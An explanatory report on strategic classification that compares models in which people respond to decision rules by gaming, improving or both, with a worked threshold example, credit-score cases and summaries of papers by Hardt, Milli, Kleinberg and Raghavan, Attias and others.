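# Strategic classification when people can both improve and game: why the two responses must be modelled together

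## Decision rules, and the two ways people respond to them

Strategic classification studies decision rules for cases where the people being judged can change what the rules measure. Banks, universities and employers choose among applicants partly by their scores and records, and applicants have some control over both. The field uses machine learning to build such rules from data, and game theory to model how people behave once they know the rule.

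*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the basic model and opens with an example from school admissions. A child's success at school correlates strongly with the number of books in the parents' home, so an admissions office could in theory use that number to help predict how well an applicant will do. Once parents know that the number matters, they can buy books that nobody will read, and the number is no longer useful. Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

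Buying books that go unread does nothing for a child, but a candidate who expects a hard exam may respond by learning the subject. A model in which every response resembles the unread books cannot represent this. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) raised this objection to the earlier work, arguing that some of the effort people put into scoring well is effort that the school or employer wants to see.

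### Classifiers, thresholds and errors

A classifier is a rule that turns observable facts about a case into a guess about something unknown. For example, a bank can use features such as an applicant's credit history and income to predict whether the applicant will repay a loan. The outcome, repayment or default, is the label. The attribute is the hidden quality behind the features, in this case the applicant's true quality as a borrower. In an exam, the score is the feature and the candidate's command of the subject is the attribute. The agent is the person or organisation subject to the decision, and the decision maker is whoever sets the rule. Some papers call the decision maker the "principal", "firm", "institution" or "learner".

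Many rules in this literature reduce an agent's features to a single score and accept every agent whose score is at or above a threshold. A false positive occurs when the rule accepts an agent whose true label is negative, such as a borrower who will default. A false negative occurs when it rejects an agent whose true label is positive, such as a borrower who would have repaid. Raising the threshold makes false positives rarer and false negatives more common.

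If people do not respond to the rule, the best threshold follows from the losses caused by the two kinds of error. Let *p* be the probability of a good outcome given the agent's features. The expected loss from saying yes is (1 − *p*) times the loss from a false positive, and the expected loss from saying no is *p* times the loss from a false negative. When the two errors cause equal losses, the decision maker should say yes whenever *p* is above one half. If a bad loan costs the bank four times as much as a missed good one, the cutoff rises to four fifths.

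This calculation assumes a fixed population. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that the standard set-up gives every combination of features and outcome a fixed weight, so nothing the decision maker does can alter the outcome. They add that real decisions often violate this assumption. For example, a school may step in because a student is predicted to drop out, and the student then stays. Strategic classification drops a related part of the assumption, because agents know the rule and change their features in response.

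### The order of play

The models share a sequence of moves, which Podimata (2025) describes in the field survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*. In its simplest form, where each agent acts once, the sequence is as follows.

1. Each agent starts with some features, which come from a population whose overall distribution the decision maker may know or may have to learn from data.
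2. The decision maker announces a rule and commits to it, without having seen the individual agent.
3. The agent looks at the rule and at their own position, and chooses how to change their features, if at all.
4. The decision maker sees the changed features, not the original ones, and applies the rule.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other replies to it. The agent's reply in step 3, called the best response, is the action with the largest value net of cost. The decision maker chooses the rule in step 2 with that reply in mind.

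In Hardt and colleagues' model, a yes is worth +1 to the agent and a no is worth −1, so no agent will accept a cost above 2 to turn a no into a yes. With a threshold rule and costs that rise with the distance moved, the population falls into three groups. Agents who already pass stay where they are. So do agents so far below the threshold that reaching it would cost more than 2. Those in between move up to the threshold and no further, since extra points would add cost without any benefit.

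The assumption that agents know the rule is strong. Podimata notes that people seldom have full information about the rules they face, and Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, concede that people are unlikely to play exact best responses in practice. Still, secrecy is a poor alternative. Hardt and colleagues observe that information about a classifier can leak, that outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions, and that regulation sometimes requires disclosure. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that a secret rule is unfair because it favours insiders who know how it works. Full knowledge is therefore a reasonable worst case to assume for a rule that must keep working in public use.

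### Improvement and gaming

An agent can raise a feature by improving or by gaming. Improvement raises the feature by raising the attribute behind it, which can also change the label. Gaming raises the feature without changing the attribute or the label.

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) uses the example of an exam, where cheating raises only a candidate's score but studying raises both their score and their learning. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a loan applicant, who can take a course in managing money or merely shift spending between credit cards. Both may raise the applicant's credit score by the same amount, but only the course might make the applicant a safer borrower.

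Gaming is documented in American credit scoring. A cardholder can name someone else as an "authorized user" of the account, and the account's whole payment history then appears on that person's credit record. From 2007 companies sold this status to strangers, who acquired years of somebody else's on-time payments without ever receiving the card or the account number. In *Credit Where None is Due?* (2010), the US Federal Reserve economists Avery, Brevoort and Canner simulated the effect by adding one old account with a high limit and a spotless history to each of about 232,000 real credit records. Scores, measured as percentiles from 0 to 100, rose by an average of 6.9 points. People whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points, from a starting average of 37.9. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers, the group lenders regard as riskiest, moved into the next category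 up. The added account did not make anyone more likely to repay. It was also an unusually good account, so these figures are closer to the maximum gain than to a typical one.

The same study shows why a decision maker might hesitate to drop such a feature. Scores that included authorized-user accounts predicted repayment very slightly better than scores that left them out. But the records dated from 2003, before the trade in strangers' accounts began. A feature that is informative when people have no reason to manipulate it can stop being informative once they start manipulating it.

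An action can count as gaming even when nobody intends to deceive. Parents often add a child to a credit card to help the child learn to manage credit. Money (2026) reported that researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who followed credit records over 16 years, estimated that this raises young adults' scores by about 30 points. Those borrowers were then 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall seriously behind on their debts than people who had reached similar scores unaided. The borrowed history had raised their scores above their true quality. Hardt and colleagues likewise use "gaming" for conduct that need not be dishonest or against any rule.

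Qualified people also game decision rules. Milli and colleagues mention creditworthy people who open a certain number of credit lines within a certain time just to raise their scores. These people still deserve approval, so a lender who could detect gaming and refused everyone who did it would turn away some good borrowers.

Many real actions are harder to sort than cheating and studying. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who lists seven kinds of test preparation. Supporters of high-stakes tests hope for three of them (working harder, working more effectively and teaching more) and plainly not for cheating. Reallocation, alignment and coaching fall in between, where a pupil may learn something real or only how to do well on the test. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give a formal criterion: whether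 the agent's action causes the true label to change or only the prediction.

### One agent with both options

A model can allow only gaming, as Hardt and colleagues' does, allow only improvement, or divide the population in advance into people who game and people who improve. In a joint model, each agent chooses among gaming, improving and doing nothing, so the share of people who improve is a result of the rule. If the bank moves its threshold, an applicant who would have taken the money-management course may rent a credit history instead, or the reverse, and a model with fixed types cannot represent that switch.

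People choose between improving and gaming based on each action's cost and effect. Ahmadi and colleagues assume that each agent takes the least costly action that earns a positive decision, provided the cost is less than the decision is worth to them. The classifier's decision depends only on the result of the action, so it cannot reward honest effort more than gaming that produces the same result. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh also let the two options differ in their effect on the score. In their main case, cheating costs less but studying is more likely to produce a large gain, and both gains are partly a matter of luck. A candidate must therefore weigh the lower cost of cheating against the better chance of success from studying.

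A decision maker who tries to prevent gaming may also prevent improvement. A higher threshold can keep out unqualified agents who game, but it can also make acceptance unattainable for agents who would have improved to earn it. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe the extreme case, a rule whose outcome no behaviour can affect, which eliminates gaming but also any chance that the rule will encourage people to learn.

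Joint models of repeated decisions are especially recent. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) report in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* that earlier studies of long-run behaviour allowed agents either to improve or to game, but not both. They present their model as the first multi-stage model to include both responses.

### The worked example

This report compares the models using the same small example. As in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026), the example has a hidden attribute, an observed score, and gaming that is easier than improving. The numbers are invented and do not describe any real bank or exam.

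| Element | Value |
|---|---|
| Attribute before the agent acts | *x*, known only to the agent |
| Points of improvement | *a*, at a cost of 0.8 each |
| Points of gaming | *g*, at a cost of 0.5 each |
| Attribute after the agent acts | *x* + *a* |
| Score the decision maker observes | *x* + *a* + *g* |
| Qualified | if *x* + *a* is at least 5 |
| Decision | yes if the score is at least the threshold *τ* |
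| Value of a yes to the agent | 2 |

The agent knows *τ* and chooses non-negative *a* and *g* to maximise the value of the decision (2 for a yes, 0 for a no) minus the cost, 0.8*a* + 0.5*g*. All agents face the same costs and differ only in where they start.

For example, an agent with an attribute of 4 may want a score of 5. One point of improvement costs 0.8 and raises both the attribute and the score to 5, so the agent becomes qualified. One point of gaming costs 0.5 and shows the decision maker the same score of 5, but the attribute stays at 4 and the agent remains unqualified.

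Models differ on what an agent does when the cost exactly equals the benefit. Hardt and colleagues assume the agent does not act. The example follows *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026), which assumes the agent does. The choice matters only for agents in this exact position.

The decision maker wants to accept agents who are qualified after they have acted and reject everyone else. Which threshold does this best, and does the answer depend on which responses the model allows?

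A result by Shrivastava and colleagues gives some reason to expect that the best decision threshold depends on whether people's responses can change their labels. They study a model with a single feature, where a higher value always means a better chance of a good outcome, and compare the thresholds that produce the fewest errors under different assumptions. The threshold is lowest if nobody responds to the rule and highest if people respond but their labels stay fixed. If responses can also change labels, the best threshold lies between those two, though it may equal either.

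## Models that allow only one response: all gaming, or all improvement

The simplest models let agents respond in only one way. If agents can only game, the most accurate threshold is well above the level at which someone counts as qualified. If agents can only improve, the threshold can be at that level or somewhat above it.

### Signals that add nothing

Economists studied costly signals decades before machine learning researchers did. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, modelled employers who cannot observe an applicant's ability, so use education as a guide. The lecture slides *Signaling* note that the model assumes education has no effect on productivity. Education can still separate applicants because more able people find it easier to obtain. If the higher wage makes a degree worthwhile for able applicants but not for others, only able applicants will get one. Employers are then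 right to pay graduates more, even though the degree did not make them more productive.

The drawback, as Autor (2016) notes in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, is that a free market can produce too much information of this kind, since what a signal reveals may be worth less to society than the signal costs.

Gaming-only models of classification have a similar structure. The agent's action does not raise quality, and better-qualified agents need less effort to reach a given score. In Spence's model, this is because ability makes education easier. In the worked example, each point takes the same effort for every agent, but better-qualified agents need to gain fewer points.

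### Raising the threshold by what agents can fake

Hardt and colleagues name a 2011 paper by Brückner and Scheffer as the closest earlier work on classification. Brückner and Scheffer also used a Stackelberg game, but they concentrated on linear classifiers and on costs that grow with the square of the distance moved. They defined the best rule for a particular sample, while Hardt and colleagues defined it for the whole population and so also had to show that a rule learned from a sample would work on new people. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) groups both papers' models as one-shot games.

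Hardt and colleagues make the gaming-only assumption in how they count errors. They count a decision as correct if the rule's output for the agent's changed features matches the agent's original label, so nothing the agent does can turn a wrong acceptance into a right one.

Suppose that agents in the worked example can only game. A yes is worth 2 and each point of gaming costs 0.5, so an agent will game by at most 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 points. Under a threshold *τ*, everyone whose attribute is at least *τ* − 4 therefore gets a yes. The decision maker wants to accept exactly the agents whose attribute is at least 5, so it sets *τ* − 4 = 5, which gives a threshold of 9. An agent who starts at 5 needs exactly 4 points and gets a yes. An agent who starts at 4.9 would need 4.1 points, at a cost of 2.05, and does nothing because that is more than a yes is worth.

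The general rule is to start with the threshold that would be best if nobody responded and raise it by the most that an agent would be willing to fake. Shrivastava and colleagues give the formula for a score that is a weighted sum of features. If feature *j* has weight *w<sub>j</sub>* and costs *α<sub>j</sub>* per unit to raise, and a yes is worth *V* to the agent, the threshold should rise by *V* times the largest value of *w<sub>j</sub>*/*α<sub>j</sub>*. Agents put all their effort into the feature that raises the score most per unit of cost, so only that feature determines the size of the shift. In the worked example, the weight is 1, the cost is 0.5 and the value is 2, so the threshold again rises by 4.

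Shrivastava and colleagues also prove that the shifted rule accepts exactly the people the original rule would have accepted if nobody had responded. Gaming therefore does not reduce the decision maker's accuracy in this model, provided that all agents face the same costs and the decision maker knows them.

At a threshold of 9, no unqualified agent games, because none of them can fake enough points to reach it. The only agents who fake points are qualified ones who start between 5 and 9, and they do so because the decision maker expected them to and raised the threshold.

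A decision maker who does not know where qualification begins has to find the threshold from data. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for what they call separable costs, where each set of features has its own cost and moving from one set to another costs the difference. Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs the price of 50 books. The method uses labelled examples of people who have not yet responded. For each candidate threshold, it counts two kinds of error: people with a negative label who could reach the threshold at an acceptable cost, and people with a positive label who could not. The decision maker then publishes the threshold with the fewest errors.

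This works however complicated the true pattern of qualification is, because with separable costs the decision maker only has to choose a single cutoff. But Hardt and colleagues prove that without restrictions on costs, no efficient method can get very close to the best rule in every case, even if the decision maker knows everyone's correct label. Their proof assumes that P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe.

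They also tested the approach on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They set the cost of changing a message at roughly the revenue the spammer would lose by changing it, and allowed for errors in that estimate. Their rule was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost estimate was quite inaccurate.

### What qualified people pay

A threshold of 9 is accurate, but qualified agents bear the cost. An agent who starts at 5 spends 2 to obtain a decision worth 2 and so gains nothing. Milli and colleagues define the social burden as the average, over all agents whose true label is positive, of the smallest cost that would earn each one a yes. This cost is zero for an agent who already passes. They prefer this measure because it does not depend on whether agents actually respond optimally.

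They prove that any threshold more accurate than the one that would be best without gaming also imposes a higher social burden. As the threshold rises from that level, accuracy improves until the threshold reaches the highest score that a borderline person would game to reach, and then falls. The burden never falls as the threshold rises.

If attributes in the worked example are spread evenly from 0 to 10, a threshold of 5 wrongly accepts the 40% of agents who start between 1 and 5, but imposes no burden on qualified agents. A threshold of 7 halves the errors to 20%, with an average burden of 0.2 per qualified agent. A threshold of 9 removes the remaining errors but raises the average burden to 0.8. Removing the second half of the errors adds three times as much burden as removing the first half, because a higher threshold burdens more qualified agents and burdens each of them more.

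Milli and colleagues argue that the right choice will often lie between the two extremes. An aid organisation allocating relief after a disaster would not want to make people in need prove it at great expense, but it also has to keep its limited supplies from going to people who are gaming the rule. A decision maker might also raise the threshold gradually, since people take time to learn how to game a new rule. Milli and colleagues mention, for example, self-published romance authors who traded advice in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations.

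The burden can also differ between groups. Suppose two groups have the same distribution of attributes, but each point of gaming costs members of one group 1 instead of 0.5. They will game by at most 2 points, so a threshold of 9 rejects those who start between 5 and 7, although they are qualified. Milli and colleagues show that when one group's costs are a fixed multiple of another's, the gap between the groups' burdens grows as the threshold rises.

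Two groups can face unequal burdens even when their costs are equal. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. If every point costs the same to gain, a higher threshold then widens the gap between the two groups' burdens. Because the cost per point is assumed rather than measured, the exercise shows the direction of the effect but cannot establish its size.

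These results treat any burden of responding as a loss. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that a burden on qualified people may be acceptable if the rule also leads unqualified people to improve. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) find that when some features cause the outcome, agents can be better off in the long run with an institution that anticipates their responses than with one that ignores those responses.

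### Investing in a skill

The improvement-only tradition also began in economics. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, studied workers who decide whether to acquire a skill before an employer assesses them. The employer sees only an imperfect score and sets a higher threshold for groups in which it expects fewer skilled workers. Acquiring the skill is then rewarded less often in those groups, so fewer of their members acquire it, and the employer's low expectation proves correct.

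Coate and Loury show that this can happen between groups that start out with equal endowments. They also show that affirmative action does not always cure it, and can itself lead to employers correctly seeing the groups as unequally productive.

Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, extend this model from single scores to many features and to any kind of decision rule. Their agents choose whether to become qualified, and their features then follow from that choice. Let *w* be the value of a yes and *C* the agent's cost of becoming qualified. Let TPR be the share of qualified people whom the rule accepts (the true positive rate) and FPR the share of unqualified people whom it accepts (the false positive rate). A qualified person can expect *w* × TPR − *C*, and an unqualified person *w* × FPR, so an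 agent invests if

*w* × (TPR − FPR) > *C*.

If being accepted is worth 2 and the rule accepts 90% of qualified people and 30% of unqualified people, everyone whose cost of investing is below 1.2 will invest. A rule that accepts everyone or no one gives no reason to invest, because the two acceptance rates are equal. The incentive is strongest when the rule makes no mistakes. In this model a more accurate rule therefore encourages more people to become qualified, whereas in Milli and colleagues' model greater accuracy only increases the burden on qualified people.

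Liu and colleagues then let the institution update its rule as the share of qualified people changes. If a perfect rule exists for everyone, there is only one equilibrium in which anyone invests, and it has the highest qualified share that any rule could produce. If each group needs a different rule but the institution must use the same one for all, the outcome may favour one group.

Suppose a score of 0.5 separates qualified from unqualified members of group A, and a score of 0.6 does so for group B. The groups are the same size, and the institution gains as much from accepting a qualified person as it loses from accepting an unqualified one. Individuals' costs of investing are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and being accepted is worth 0.5 to each of them. Liu and colleagues' formulas then give two stable outcomes. With a threshold of 0.5, 50% of group A and about 42% of group B become qualified,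 and with a threshold of 0.6, 40% of group A and 50% of group B do. Each group invests most when the threshold fits its own members, because the rule then classifies them without error.

The two kinds of model also give different results for subsidies. Liu and colleagues find that lowering a disadvantaged group's cost of investing raises the share of its members who become qualified. They contrast this with subsidies for manipulation, such as paying for test preparation that raises a student's score without making the student readier for college. Earlier work found that such subsidies could harm the group they were meant to help.

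### Why a slightly strict threshold can make no errors

In *PAC Learning with Improvements*, Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025) ask how well a decision maker can learn a rule from examples when agents can improve. Researchers in PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning work out how many labelled examples are enough to find, with high probability, a rule whose error rate is below a chosen level.

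The model differs from Hardt and colleagues' in a single term. Let *x* be the agent's starting position and *x′* its position after responding. Let *h* be the published rule and *f\** the rule that gives the true label.

- If agents can only game, an error occurs when *h*(*x′*) differs from *f\**(*x*).
- If agents can only improve, an error occurs when *h*(*x′*) differs from *f\**(*x′*).

In the improvement case, the decision maker compares the decision with what the agent has become.

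Suppose that agents are qualified if their attribute is at least *θ*, and that they can improve it by up to *r*. Attias and colleagues show that any threshold from *θ* to *θ* + *r* makes no errors. It accepts no unqualified agents, because everyone who reaches it is qualified by then. It also rejects no qualified agents, because anyone who was qualified from the start needs to improve by at most *r* to reach it.

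In the worked example, a point of improvement costs 0.8, so an agent will improve by at most 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5 points. Any threshold from 5 to 7.5 therefore produces no errors. A lower threshold would accept some agents who remained unqualified, and a higher one would reject some agents who start just over 5 and would need to improve by more than 2.5 points to reach it.

This range makes learning easier. In the standard theory, a decision maker who learns a threshold from a finite sample can bring the error rate close to zero but cannot expect to hit the exact boundary. With improving agents, the threshold only needs to fall within the range. Attias and colleagues' method sets it at the lowest score of any qualified person in the sample. Suppose again that attributes are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The method makes no errors if at least one person in the sample falls between 5 and 7.5. Each person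 has a one in four chance of falling there, so with 11 examples the chance that at least one does is about 96%.

The method picks the strictest threshold that fits the data to avoid accepting positions below the true boundary. If the rule accepted such a position, other people might move there and stop, since they respond to the published rule without knowing the true one. A strict rule may wrongly reject people just above the boundary, but they can usually pass with some effort.

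Attias and colleagues use an extreme case to show how much damage such a position can do. Every position from 1/4 to 3/4 on a line is qualified except for one hidden point. Agents inside that range cannot move, and agents outside it can move anywhere. A finite sample is unlikely to include the hidden point, so a learner cannot know where it is. If the learner accepts most of the range, it may well accept the hidden point too, and the analysis assumes the worst case, in which all the agents outside the range move there. If it accepts little of the range, it rejects many qualified agents who cannot move. Either way, the expected error is at least 25%, although the problem would be easy without improvement, so the ability to improve can make learning harder as well as easier.

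Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, study a learner that must choose from a given family of rules. They show that learning succeeds whatever improvements agents can make exactly when the family meets two conditions. The first, from standard learning theory, limits how varied the rules can be. The second is that, for any sample with at least one negative example, the rules that fit the sample include a most cautious one, which accepts only what all the others accept. Thresholds meet the second condition because the highest threshold that fits the data accepts the fewest people.

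Sharma and Sun also relax the assumption that past labels are reliable. A weak student may pass because the questions happened to cover the few topics they had revised, so a past success does not prove that a score is safe to accept. For some common patterns of error, they show how to build rules that do as well as possible despite the noise. They also study agents who arrive one after another, when more and more of them may exploit a mistake in the published rule. For this setting, Sharma and Sun again use cautious rules, here based on majority votes among candidate rules.

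Attias and colleagues compared cautious and ordinary classifiers on three real data sets (income, online learning and law school) and one artificial one. They trained the ordinary neural networks in the usual way and the cautious ones with a heavier penalty for false positives, then simulated improvements by the people the networks had rejected. The cautious networks began with more errors, but their error rates fell quickly as people improved, in some cases to zero. For the ordinary networks, new false positives largely cancelled the gains. The experiment treats one model fitted to each data set as the truth about who is qualified, so it tests the method on realistic data but does not show that real people would improve this way.

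An error rate of zero does not show how much effort already qualified people had to make, or how many people became qualified. Attias and colleagues say they do not count the effort of already qualified people as an error. *Online Learning with Improving Agents* (2026) also counts only classification errors and leaves any unnecessary burden on agents to future work. In the worked example, a threshold of 5 leads everyone who starts between 2.5 and 5 to improve enough to qualify. At 6, only those who start at 3.5 or above do so. At 7.5, improving far enough is not worth the effort for any unqualified agent, and the only people who respond are already qualified. All three thresholds produce no errors, but a threshold of 5 gets the most people qualified and requires no extra effort from those who already are.

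Attias and colleagues propose a second measure for this purpose, which counts the unqualified people who could have become qualified but have no way to get a positive decision under the published rule. They show that in one setting, where agents move between linked positions in a network, a learner with enough examples can reduce both this measure and the error rate to zero.

### Using each rule in the other world

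A decision maker who makes the wrong assumption will choose the wrong threshold. The table shows what happens in the worked example when agents can only game and when they can only improve.

| Threshold | Agents can only game | Agents can only improve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Accepts unqualified agents who start between 1 and 5 | No errors; agents who start between 2.5 and 5 become qualified |
| 7.5 | Accepts unqualified agents who start between 3.5 and 5 | No errors; nobody new becomes qualified |
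| 9 | No errors; qualified agents who start below 9 pay up to 2 each | Rejects qualified agents who start between 5 and 6.5 |

Every threshold makes errors in at least one of the two worlds, because improvement costs more than gaming and agents can therefore improve by fewer points than they can fake. If both cost 0.5 per point, agents could improve or fake by 4 points, and a threshold of 9 would make no errors in either world. That threshold would still be a poor choice in the improvement world, since it would not lead any unqualified agent to become qualified.

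If we count only errors, setting the threshold too high looks less harmful than setting it too low. If attributes are spread evenly from 0 to 10, a threshold of 5 in the gaming world misjudges 40% of agents, and a threshold of 9 in the improvement world misjudges 15%. But the threshold of 9 also discourages people who would have improved. In the improvement world, 75% of agents end up qualified under a threshold of 5 and only 50% under a threshold of 9. The error rate does not include the 25% who would have qualified under the lower threshold, because they stay unqualified and the rule correctly rejects them.

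The decision maker may not be able to tell from scores alone whether people can only game or can only improve, since those who respond to a threshold of 5 end up at exactly 5 either way. The difference appears later, when people who gamed default on their loans or fail their courses and people who improved do not.

### Where each assumption is reasonable

The gaming-only assumption was meant for cases where the truth about a person is fixed before they respond. For example, a spammer who rewords an advertisement to get it past a filter is still sending spam, and a family's need for disaster relief does not depend on how it fills in the form. The assumption also suits features that correlate with the quality of interest but do not cause it, such as the number of books in a home, and decisions made so soon after a rule is announced that nobody has time to improve.

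A model that treats every response as gaming fits less well when the same action, such as taking a course, can raise both the feature and the quality behind it. Shrivastava and colleagues call the assumption of fixed labels "often too restrictive" for this reason. A lender who treats all such actions as gaming will set the threshold too high and turn away people who have become good borrowers.

The improvement-only assumption was meant for cases where people can get the result only by acquiring the quality itself. Liu and colleagues give the examples of earning a degree and gaining experience on a team project, and Attias and colleagues use paying off high-interest debt. The assumption is most reasonable when the decision maker measures the quality directly and can prevent cheating, as in a supervised test of a skill the job requires. For it to hold, people must have a way to improve, and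 faking must be impossible or at least less attractive than improving.

Some actions, such as test preparation, can fit either assumption. Sharma and Sun describe a school that publishes a cutoff for a standardised test. Students just below the cutoff then sign up for extra courses. The school should raise its cutoff if the courses teach only how to take the test, but if they teach the subject, it should welcome everyone who reaches the original one.

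## Real and wasted effort in the same agent, 2018 to 2022

A student who faces a test can study for it, cheat on it, or do some of each. Starting in 2018, computer scientists modelled agents with all these options and asked which rules lead them to choose the useful kind of effort. The answer depends on how much effort each action takes and how many things the decision maker can measure. Economists had already studied a similar problem in employment, where an employer can measure some of an employee's tasks but not others.

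### Rewarding measurable work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as creative thinking and written communication, and preferred a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

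In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total. For example, an owner who hires a builder to renovate a home can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder is courteous or attends to detail. A job done with neither courtesy nor attention to detail is worth nothing to the owner. If the owner pays a bonus for finishing on time, the builder puts all their attention into speed, because nothing else raises their pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed fee is then better than any bonus that rises in proportion to measured performance. The result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and divide it as the owner asks.

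An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. If the employer cannot measure the task, only the second method is available. Similarly, Holmstrom and Milgrom note that if workers can cheat by manipulating the measure itself, the best bonus balances the effort wasted on cheating against the real work the bonus encourages.

### From effort to features

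Kleinberg and Raghavan study the same conflict in tests, credit scores and rankings. Unlike the home owner, their evaluator observes several features and loses nothing by awarding a high score.

1. The agent has a budget of effort, *B*, and divides it among several actions. The amount that goes to action *j* is *x<sub>j</sub>*, and the full list of amounts is the effort profile.
2. A matrix converts effort into features. Its entry *α<sub>ji</sub>* is the contribution of one unit of action *j* to feature *i*. The feature's value is *F<sub>i</sub>* = *f<sub>i</sub>*(Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *α<sub>ji</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*), where *f<sub>i</sub>* is an increasing function that may have diminishing returns.
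3. The evaluator, who observes the features but not the effort, announces a rule that turns features into a score.
4. The agent chooses the effort profile that gives the highest score.

Kleinberg and Raghavan consider only monotone rules, under which raising a feature never lowers an agent's score. The agent must also always be able to get a higher score by raising some feature, so agents use their whole budget. The simplest monotone rules are linear rules, which add up the features with fixed weights, as when a teacher counts the exam for 60% of the grade and homework for 40%.

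The evaluator decides which actions are desirable, and the undesirable ones need not involve deceit. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the writer Virginia Eubanks, who argues that families may avoid food stamps or public housing if a child-welfare risk score counts their past use of these services.

Their main example is a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. The student can study, which helps with both, or cheat on either one. Suppose an hour of each action earns the following points, with no diminishing returns.

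| One hour of | Test points | Homework points |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 |
| Studying | 2 | 2 |
| Copying homework answers | 0 | 3 |

An hour of studying adds 2 points to a student's test score and 2 to their homework score, while an hour of cheating on the test or copying homework adds 3 points to that score alone. If only one score counts, the student cheats on it. If the teacher adds the two scores together, an hour of studying earns 4 points and an hour of either kind of cheating earns 3, so the student studies. Studying is the best choice as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

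If an hour of studying instead earns only 1 point on each, the student can replace that hour with 20 minutes of cheating on the test and 20 minutes of copying, get the same two scores, and have 20 minutes left to raise them further. No choice of weights, and no other monotone rule, will make this student study.

An evaluator may want to measure more than one thing, as an example from Kleinberg and Raghavan shows. A review website ranks restaurants by their ratings and by how many people visit. A restaurant can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food raises both numbers at once.

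### Why a weighted sum is enough

The student's choice depends on whether other actions can replace studying at a lower total effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan measure this for any action *j* by its substitutability, *κ<sub>j</sub>*. This is the least effort, spread over any of the actions, that contributes at least as much to every feature as one unit of action *j* does:

*κ<sub>j</sub>* = min Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *y<sub>k</sub>*, subject to Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *α<sub>ki</sub>y<sub>k</sub>* ≥ *α<sub>ji</sub>* for every feature *i*, and *y<sub>k</sub>* ≥ 0.

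*κ* is never above 1, because one unit of action *j* can always replace itself. If an hour of studying earns 1 point on each piece of work, 40 minutes of cheating can replace it, so *κ* is 2/3. If it earns 2 points on each, replacing it with cheating would take 80 minutes, 40 of each kind. That is longer than the hour of studying itself, so *κ* is 1.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if *κ<sub>j</sub>* is below 1, no monotone rule leads the agent to put any effort into action *j*. If *κ<sub>j</sub>* equals 1, some linear rule (a weighted sum) leads the agent to put the whole budget into it. So whenever a monotone rule can induce an action, a linear rule can too.

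The first half of the proof is the swap that the student made. The second half uses a standard result about linear programs, the type of problem that defines *κ<sub>j</sub>*. Each such minimisation problem has a dual, which is a maximisation problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual problem is to choose weights on the features so that action *j* earns as much as possible per unit of effort, on condition that no action earns more than 1. When *κ<sub>j</sub>* is 1, action *j* earns exactly 1 under the best weights, so no other action earns more. In the student's case, a weight of one quarter on each score achieves this, since an hour of studying earns 1 and an hour of cheating earns 0.75.

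Whether an evaluator can induce an action does not depend on the agent's budget or on diminishing returns, although the weights needed to induce it may. By the same theorem, if a rule can induce some mix of studying and attending class, then every other mix of the two has a linear rule that induces it.

These results assume that the evaluator knows how each action affects each feature. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* that much of the research on encouraging improvement makes the same assumption. Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that the agent cares about every extra point of the score, and they leave open the case where the result is only yes or no. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies that case, with agents who need only a good enough chance of passing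 and may not fully understand the rule.

### Students who differ

Kleinberg and Raghavan's rule is for a single agent or a group of identical agents. *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms* (Alon, Dobson and colleagues, 2020) studies the case where one rule has to work for agents with different abilities, as a grading scheme must.

In their example, student A can cheat only on homework and student B only on the test. A student who spends all their time cheating gets 9 points on the piece of work they can cheat on and nothing on the other. A student who spends all their time studying gets 4 points on the piece they cannot cheat on and *p* points on the one they can. The teacher could get either student alone to study by ignoring the piece that student cheats on, but it is harder to get both to study under the same rule.

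- If *p* is 6, adding the two scores works, because studying earns 10 points and cheating earns 9.
- If *p* is 4, no weighted sum works. To stop A from cheating, the test must count for at least 1.25 times as much as homework, and to stop B, homework must count for at least 1.25 times as much as the test. But the teacher can grade both students on the lower of their two scores. Time spent cheating raises one score and reduces the other, so both students study.
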